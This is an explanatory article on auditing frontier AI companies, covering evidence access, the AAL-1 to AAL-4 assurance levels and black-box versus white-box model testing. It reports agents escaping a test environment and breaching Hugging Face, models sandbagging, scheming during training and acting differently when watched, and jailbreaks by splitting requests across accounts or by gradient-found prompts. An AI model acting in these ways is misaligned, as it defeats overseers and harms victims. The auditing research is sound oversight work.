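# AI auditing frameworks and standards, and the evidence they let auditors see

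## What an AI audit is and what access to evidence means

An AI audit checks an AI company, or one of its systems, against stated criteria, which may be a law, a technical standard, or the company's own promises. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation checks the company, which is called the auditee. Customers, insurers and governments cannot see inside the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time), and they have good reason not to take a company's word about its safety.

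An audit's conclusion can be no stronger than the evidence behind it, and the auditee usually holds that evidence. It has the model, the logs and the test results, and it employs the people who know what happened. Financial auditors face the same problem. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, requires evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Adding more weak evidence of the same kind does not make it reliable. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to show that a safeguard works, and the auditor has to test whether documents the company produced are accurate and complete.

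A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to disclose that. PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires the report either to give an opinion or to state that the auditor cannot give one. The auditor can also give a qualified opinion, which vouches for the accounts except for some named matter. Restrictions on the audit's scope are among the grounds for a qualified opinion quoted by the Center for Audit Quality (2020), an American auditing-industry group. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the financial rules as precedent. The precedent is milder than their proposal, because IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, the South African regulator's edition of the international rule, describes accounts with missing evidence only as ones that "may be" materially misstated.

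### How an audit differs from other checks

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit in terms of two activities, verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power behind a model. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation. In everyday use, "evaluation" means only a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which is one part of an audit. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such tests don't establish whether the company protects the model from theft or follows its own release policy.

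In an internal audit, the auditors are the company's own employees. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary consultancy whose audit team reviews a smile detector for photo booths before the client gets it. Brundage and colleagues think internal audits depend too much on the company to give credible assurance by themselves.

Certification results in a certificate stating that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the example of organic food in the United States, where private certifiers visit producers and check them against a federal standard. Shoppers see the label but not the inspector's notes.

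An incident investigation tries to establish how and why one harmful event happened. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

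The boundary between third-party and internal audits can be unclear. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues (2022), the audit covered the documentation of a single candidate assessment and included no independent examination of HireVue's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards.

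### The evidence: model, technical records, organisation

Most of the debate about access concerns the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). Brundage and colleagues also include the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action, in grey-box access. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the full model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and can fine-tune it (train it further). Some researchers hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

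The version of the model the auditor gets also matters. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so an auditor who wants to know how much harm it could do if those safeguards failed needs a version without them.

Another kind of evidence is the technical records around the model, which include information about training data, saved earlier versions, system logs, and the company's own test results with the prompts and scoring rules that produced them. For AI agents, which take many steps on their own, the most informative record is the transcript, a log of one run that shows the agent's actions and often its chain of thought. An auditor who has the model but no records can measure what it does today, but can't see what it did last month or why the company thought it was safe to release.

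Evidence about the organisation includes decision logs, board minutes, incident reports and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see these because a model can do harm even if no outside customer uses it, when the company uses it in its own work (internal deployment). Auditors can also look for large undeclared models by comparing the computing power a company used with the training runs it declared. This is technically hard, and at the lower levels of the four-level assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors will probably have to take the computing figures on trust.

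Interviews are less useful as evidence when auditors can't freely choose whom to interview. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits missed several major violations. The study attributes this partly to managers who screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them.

### Time, computing power and the right to publish

An auditor with good access can still run out of time or computing power for tests, or be unable to publish the findings. These limits get less attention than limits on model access, but they can weaken an audit just as much.

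Goyal and colleagues measured how some of these resources interact. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out an audit task using the information they gave it. They varied how deeply the probe could access the model, how many queries or transcripts it got, and its size, which stood in for computing power. Which resource mattered most depended heavily on the task.

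One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more of them.

In the next task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No amount of extra data or computing power improved that score, but access to the model's internals did.

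Lie detection on four language models with up to 72 billion parameters fell in between. On average, 100 transcripts with a view of one internal layer gave a higher score (0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without one (0.90), and 3,000 transcripts with that view gave 0.98. But these probes were tested on the same type of lie they had trained on. On new types, the average with full access and the most data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67.

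These numbers should not be used to estimate how much extra data would make up for a lack of access to a model's internals in a real audit. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, and the size of a probe is a poor proxy for the cost of testing a frontier model. The experiments do show that how much access an auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. They also suggest that an auditor who is refused access to the internals can sometimes ask for more data instead, though not when the concern is that the company is faking the answers.

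The timing of an audit can also affect what the auditor sees, because the auditee usually knows when the auditor is coming. In a study that Raji and colleagues cite, patients at 205 English hospitals found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

Who benefits from an audit depends on who has the right to publish the results. When the hiring-software company Pymetrics commissioned an audit, it helped frame the questions, and the contract restricted how much of the results the auditors could share.

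### Whether the evidence is genuine

Even an auditor who sees everything may be looking at records that someone has altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the system under audit usually generates the evidence about itself. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it would survive:

| Grade | Typical evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
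| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, or anyone above it |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The provider |
| 2 | Records whose digital fingerprints an outside witness holds | Someone who invents the record before the fingerprint exists |
| 3 | Records produced inside hardware that vouches for what ran | Nobody, provided the hardware itself is sound |

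On this scale, white-box access to ordinary company logs is a great deal of access to grade 1 evidence.

A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services that checked its own register of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its instrument might have read only part of the content, and in 74 of those cases the reading stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit. The fingerprints were correct for the part the instrument had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to carry a statement of its scope: whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. Incompleteness seems to matter at least as much as tampering, because a company that can choose which logs to hand over has little need to forge one to mislead an auditor.

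### Early proposals, 2020 to 2023

The first detailed proposals for AI audits came out of research on bias. Outside researchers had shown, for example, that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders could test a product only after it launched, and they could see only its outputs. In 2020 Raji and colleagues (eight of the nine authors were at Google) proposed that companies audit their own systems before launch. Employees could examine training data and intermediate models that companies kept from outsiders as trade secrets. The proposed framework, SMACTR, has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors work out what the system is for and whom it might hurt, interview the people building it, gather the design documents (writing any that are missing if necessary), test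 the system, and weigh the results.

Two years later a different team, again led by Raji, argued that this could not be enough. They noted that Google had since dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, from nursing homes to children's products, and found that all gave the auditor some way to see confidential information. They called the lack of such access "the most significant vulnerability" of AI auditing. To support auditor independence, they cited a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the firm they were inspecting. Their proposed remedies included an oversight board for auditors and a public register of audit results.

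In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) adapted auditing to models that thousands of other products build on. They proposed three layers, with the findings from each informing the others: governance audits of the company, model audits before release, and application audits of the products. External auditors would conduct all three in collaboration with the organisation being audited, though the paper leaves open who those auditors should be. For governance audits, they asked for "white-box" access in an older and wider sense that covers premises, documents and staff, and they expected the full reports usually to stay private.

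Some of this has since become law. Goyal and colleagues note that New York City, California and the European Union have all adopted rules that require audits or related assessments of some AI systems. Concern has also widened from biased products to cyberattacks, stolen models and agents that evade their controls. Access to evidence has changed less. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that companies grant it through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

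### Five questions to ask of any audit

"Audit" can mean anything from a week with some documents to months inside a company, so it is more useful to ask how a given arrangement works.

1. What can the auditor see? This covers the model and its version, the technical records and the organisation, and also how long the auditor has and how much computing power.
2. Who decides? It may be the company, a contract, a regulator or a court, and it matters whether they can change the terms halfway through.
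3. How does the auditor verify the evidence? An auditor who draws a random sample of logs is in a better position than one who receives a selection.
4. What may the auditor publish? Redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication, protects real secrets. It can also remove the finding, so it matters who holds the pen.
5. Can the auditor reach evidence that other organisations hold? When an agent built by one company breaks into another, the first may have the transcripts and the second the server logs. Financial auditors have a routine for the simple version of this problem, called confirmation: an outside party, such as a bank, writes to the auditor directly. It works because the bank is willing to answer. An AI company's cloud provider, customer or victim may have no agreement with the auditor at all, and no duty to reply.

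## AI Assurance Levels: a 2026 proposal for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a way to audit entire AI companies. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels the auditor sees more, works for longer and takes less on trust, so readers can rely more on the conclusion. An AAL-1 audit lasts a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company is trying to cheat, but the authors thought it infeasible at the time of writing.

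The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. He launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), alongside the paper. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. AVERI is a think tank that works on audit standards and incentives for companies to accept audits. It runs pilots but expects accounting firms, testing firms and startups to do most of the auditing.

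The paper is not detailed enough for an auditor to follow. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it only a vision and says that real standards need much more detail. AVERI staff helped write an early standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest. Brundage calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wants a gold one.

### Why audit the company and not one model

An audit can be right about the system it examined and still give the wrong idea of how risky the company is. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

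Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing the others. A frontier developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might find good controls on the public chatbot while the company's own engineers use an unreleased model with fewer restrictions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of a testing environment, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered them.

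Configuration drift happens when the system around a model changes but the model does not. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot that cannot browse the web, and a month later the company adds browsing and loosens a filter. The model's weights are the same, but the audit no longer accurately describes the product.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet help with it when someone breaks the job into harmless-looking steps and spreads them over several accounts. Academic researchers demonstrated this technique before investigators found it in real misuse. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying.

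Finally, a company can leave its secrets poorly protected even when its product is well guarded, which Brundage and colleagues call a boundary mismatch. For example, the public interface may have strict logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring while the servers that store the model's weights have weak protection. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the interface's safeguards. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

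To avoid these errors, the auditor looks at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Computing power that nobody can account for may mean that the company has an undeclared model or has lost track of its own work. Governance covers who makes decisions and under what incentives, which helps the auditor judge how far to trust the documents those people write.

### AAL-1: limited assurance

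An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system and takes a few weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through the company's API, reads the model's chain of thought and output probabilities, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, and written statements on topics such as how it trained the model.

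The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, spends some time trying to break the safeguards, and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. These checks can reveal dangers that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They won't reveal abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems, or anything the company deliberately hides. In the paper's example, the auditor draws a suitably narrow conclusion after a three-week test, reporting "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

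One evaluation organisation or a small team can do this, with ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues admit that it would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields. One of the first examples they name is a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. The reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

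### AAL-2: moderate assurance

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and covers one or more systems as well as the company's wider practices. The auditor gets grey-box access to key systems and can remove every safeguard. The company provides samples of its training and testing logs, some of its training data, records of how it allocated computing power, and information on past incidents. It also provides its safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) and records of its decisions. The auditor interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams.

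The auditor then reruns a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the company ran them as described. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one customers get. To learn how the company actually makes decisions, the auditor compares release checklists and decision records with staff accounts.

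Such an audit can catch negligence, cherry-picked test results, basic security failures, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines. It can miss problems outside the samples, secret training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud. An AAL-2 auditor could conclude, "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", and add that the company followed its release rules for this deployment. Accredited organisations would do the audits with specialist subcontractors, and one lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit. The organisations would have to disclose their terms of engagement, avoid depending on one client for revenue, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditor and audited company.

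### AAL-3: high assurance

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years. Everything the company does is in scope unless someone shows a reason to leave it out. The auditor has white-box access to all models, the training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic proof of where they came from. The auditor can also examine any system, process or decision, interview anyone relevant, and read internal messages about safety and security in real time.

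Automated tools track changes in the models' behaviour, the company's deployments and its use of computing power. The auditors review big decisions, such as training runs and exceptions to safety rules, as the company makes them. If something important changes, the certificate automatically becomes invalid.

An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment and corner-cutting, and also large undisclosed training runs if the computing records are good enough. The example conclusion states that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". The audit can still miss very sophisticated deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion between several parties, and it can miss hardware that was compromised before it reached the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

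Several accredited auditors share the work. An oversight body receives their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Someone other than the auditee must fund the audit.

### AAL-4: very high assurance

AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", draws on arms control. Their main example is an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. Verification is continuous, with logs across the company's whole infrastructure that reveal any tampering, and several independently selected teams have full access to the organisation. These teams can inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice. They check that the hardware can provide evidence of what it ran, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers, and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses.

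Such an audit should find even fairly small hidden training runs, secret systems without safeguards, and selective disclosure. It could still miss a completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The example conclusion is that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm compliance with agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". Accredited auditors would lead the work, but governments would probably have to take part because it may require security clearances and legal force.

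### Costs, and how the forecasts have held up

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty."

| Level | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | What the auditor still takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now | Most of the company's own statements |
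| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

The lower estimates may be too low for audits that involve AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits to investigate the OpenAI agents, because it needed AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR was investigating one incident, not conducting an AAL-1 audit, but the computing bill alone falls within the range for a whole AAL-1 audit.

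AAL-2 has partly arrived. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to all four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. That goes well beyond an AAL-1 audit of one product. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of four weeks, while AAL-2 needs months, and METR calls the exercise a pilot. The forecast also depended on auditors standardising their methods. In September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

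The forecast dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still ahead, and both forecasts assumed that large investments would begin soon. One visible step came in August 2026, when AVERI tested a Google model inside a secure enclave that hid the model's weights from AVERI and the test questions from Google. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the model "frontier class", but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies it as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in a family from 2025 and small enough to run on a single chip. It probably fell outside Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI, which covers systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

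On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an arrangement that resembles AAL-3, with outside evaluators placed inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. A full AAL-3 audit by early 2027 still looks unlikely, because it requires white-box access to every model and continuous automated monitoring, and the August pilot dealt with one small model.

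### Finding what the company leaves out

A company can leave a model or a log out of what it shows the auditor, or behave well only while the auditor is watching. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, mainly for the higher assurance levels.

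Compute accounting starts with how much computing hardware the company has and how long it ran. The auditor subtracts the computing power used by the training runs and customer services the company has declared. The remainder limits how large a hidden model could be. This is useful against secret training runs, but many dangerous acts use hardly any computing power. For example, an employee can switch off a safety filter in seconds or carry the model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

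Random sampling of logs stops the company from choosing which records the auditor reads. If one log in a hundred shows a problem, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the problem appears in one log in ten thousand, the chance drops to about 3%. Sampling also works only if the auditor draws from the complete set of logs, so a company can defeat it by leaving some out.

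People inside the company may know about gaps that don't appear in any record. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties for people who report undeclared computing power or other omissions. Auditors would also compare the company's public documents with its private ones.

When a company openly refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. This goes further than ISA 705 and AS 3105, the financial auditing standards that Brundage and colleagues cite as precedent. If an AI company withheld the logs of its internal deployment, an auditor following those standards would report that nobody outside can tell whether the deployment is safe, while an auditor drawing an adverse inference would presume that it is unsafe.

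One argument for the harsher rule is that going without an auditor's opinion damages a listed company, which needs one, whereas an AI company that takes part voluntarily can carry on without it. But some refusals are legitimate, since privacy law and export controls restrict what certain people may see, and much will depend on who decides whether a justification is adequate. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration. They also want the audit report to list everything the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access, but neither measure helps with evidence the auditor doesn't know exists.

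### Who pays, and why a company would agree

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments today. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but recognise that this isn't enough, because an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that one could easily exceed that share of an AI auditor's fees.

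The paper lists alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool run by regulators, and an industry levy. It recommends none of them, and asks for progress by the end of 2026. Raji and colleagues cite an environmental-audit trial in which payment from a common fund made auditors more accurate, which is evidence for a pool. In August, when someone asked on X whether Google had paid for the Gemini test, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation. MINT Research reports that he suggested pooled funding for the wider industry, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He was firmest that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on auditees' money.

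AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and writes standards that auditors could apply, so it would benefit commercially if audits became common.

Companies might agree to audits because customers, insurers or investors insist. Kahn adds that a listed company that has never had such an audit could face lawsuits if its models cause harm and its share price falls. Brundage and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone will be enough, since some developers sell little or nothing to business customers. They want governments to require audits when buying AI, and see a case for a general legal requirement. Illinois has passed such a requirement, which takes effect in 2028.

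The events of 2026 suggest that companies will accept outsiders for short periods on agreed terms. Giving an auditor authority to examine anything for years would be a much larger concession. When OpenAI let investigators in after the Hugging Face attack, the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, according to MINT Research. An AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority to investigate this.

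Companies willing to be audited would also need auditors to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. AI companies attract many of the best candidates with higher pay. Brundage told Kahn that his solution is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. But he and his colleagues also warn in the paper that demand for audits could grow faster than the supply of good auditors and encourage corner-cutting.

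### Does more access mean more confidence?

The levels are supposed to measure confidence, but they differ mainly in how much access and time auditors get. More access and time often bring more confidence, but not always. An AAL-1 auditor who gets a model to write working attack code can be completely sure that the safeguard failed, but not that there are no other problems. The scale therefore mainly measures how much confidence a clean result justifies.

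The experiments by Goyal and colleagues showed that more access helps with some questions more than others. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none. He thinks auditors need access to people above all. The levels allow for this, with interviews starting at AAL-1 and extending to all relevant staff at AAL-3.

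Some evidence exists only at a particular time. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argued in July 2026 that a model may scheme against its developers partway through training, then hide the scheming or stop it before release. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposes that outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and the developer's response to warning signs. An auditor who arrives after training could miss all of that, even with full access to the finished model. The AAL-3 auditor reviews training runs as they happen, and so is much better placed to see this evidence.

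The model can also react to the auditor. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to, and were somewhat more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees. The effects were small on average. However, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, and that the field does not know how to solve this problem. Reading the chain of thought may therefore give an auditor less confidence than it used to.

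The usefulness of an auditor's confidence also depends on the standards the audit applies. Auditors check a company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the law contains few substantive safety standards. A company with a lax policy could pass a very thorough check of whether it follows that policy.

Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want a future oversight body to specify them more rigorously. The most useful part of the scheme may be the list of what each auditor takes on trust. A reader learns more from knowing that the auditor assumed samples were provided honestly than from knowing only that the auditor had grey-box access.

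Other published criticism is about outside audits in general. Responding to Amodei's offer, Chiodo warned that auditors with a desk and a badge make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This matters for AAL-3 because Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company continuously, citing bank and nuclear inspectors as precedents. Their safeguards include several auditors, waiting periods and an oversight body. These would help with conflicts of interest over money and careers, but would probably do less to keep friendships with staff from influencing auditors.

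Edwards and Chiodo also object to letting the company redact. Amodei would reserve the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the company's board would get the full report, and the company could publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redaction. The company could also fix problems before publication, which is good for safety but means that a company in poor shape when the auditors arrived may still publish a clean summary.

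Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a former responsible-AI lead at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Diakopoulos (2026) similarly writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that other people must act on the information audits produce. Brundage and colleagues accept this and present auditing as a complement to regulation. They also want an official body that can discipline bad auditors. That would make audits more reliable, but someone else would still have to make a company act on a bad result.

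### One company at a time

At every level, an audit covers a single company. At AAL-3, auditors may examine any of that company's own systems and decisions, and at AAL-4, many auditors all examine the same company. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other firms' models. They reason that developers control a model's basic capabilities, so auditing developers improves everything others build on top. They add that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

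That is a sensible place to start, but some evidence about a frontier model is outside the company that built it. The paper's list of systems that auditors overlook includes model weights that a developer has transferred to a customer's data centre, and the developer's agreement with its auditor does not bind that customer. In the Hugging Face case, even an AAL-3 auditor at OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's cooperation to see that company's server logs.

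Collusion between a developer and its cloud provider would be even harder to detect. If a developer trained an undeclared model on the provider's machines and the provider left the job out of its records, the developer's computing accounts would balance, and an AAL-3 auditor would have no reason to look further. AAL-4 auditors would inspect hardware and pay whistleblowers, which might expose the arrangement, but only if their authority extended to the cloud provider's machines and staff.

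## Access levels for outside testing of AI models

The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues rate audits of whole companies. Much of the research on access is about outsiders testing a single model, often shortly before its release. These testers can usually do little more than send the model prompts and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous test needs much more access.

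### The argument against relying on prompts

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. They pick the prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they think of. Casper and colleagues point out that testers can't guarantee a system is safe from a finite number of black-box queries unless they also make assumptions about the system.

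Black-box results can also mislead. A commercial chatbot is usually a model plus filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and a tester who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached those answers.

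With white-box access, testers can use gradients, which show how the output would change if the input or the weights changed slightly. They can then search for a harmful prompt systematically instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, began with researchers using the gradients of an open model to find prompts that bypassed its safeguards. The same prompts then worked on the closed models.

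Testers can also change the model's activations directly, which may trigger a failure that no known prompt triggers. They can fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

Deep access also lets auditors study what a model represents internally. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Prompting alone can only produce examples, but an auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has revealed their politics. If the classifier can't do it, Casper and colleagues say, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics. This is probably less conclusive than it sounds, because the classifier may be too crude to find information that is there. They acknowledge that such methods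 are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

Testers don't need full white-box access for every technique. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts techniques by how much access each requires. Several ways of studying what a model represents need only the activations of a single layer. Gradients, which require more access, can help reveal a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase.

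Casper and colleagues also want testers to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. If the documentation shows that the people who rated a model's answers during training were not a representative group, for instance, testers know which biases to look for. Documentation also saves testers time, because fine-tuning a large model takes carefully chosen settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding.

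### What 1,000 clean answers show

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 independent queries and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each query, the chance of 1,000 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000.

If the model then handles a million similar requests a day, that limit still allows about 3,000 failures a day, which the test can't distinguish from zero. The tester would need about three million clean answers to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

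Even this depends on several assumptions. The queries must come from the same mix as real requests. They must also be independent of each other, but testers often write many variations on one idea. The tester must recognise every failure. The tested model must be the one customers get, and it must behave during testing as it would with them.

The first assumption does not hold for attackers. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try many phrasings and can share the one that works, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic is a poor predictor of how long that person would need to find it.

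Deeper access can help testers detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model would give one specific dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who can only sample would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only for answers they think to check. Fine-tuning can test whether the model has the dangerous knowledge at all. If it doesn't, the number of phrasings an attacker tries matters much less.

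A gradient search can miss prompts that elicit harmful output, so finding none doesn't prove a model is safe. But if the same search usually finds such prompts for other models, finding none is better evidence of safety than many harmless answers to prompts the tester wrote.

### An experiment with forgotten biology

Casper and colleagues reviewed other people's experiments, many of them on image models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prompting a language model and tampering with it.

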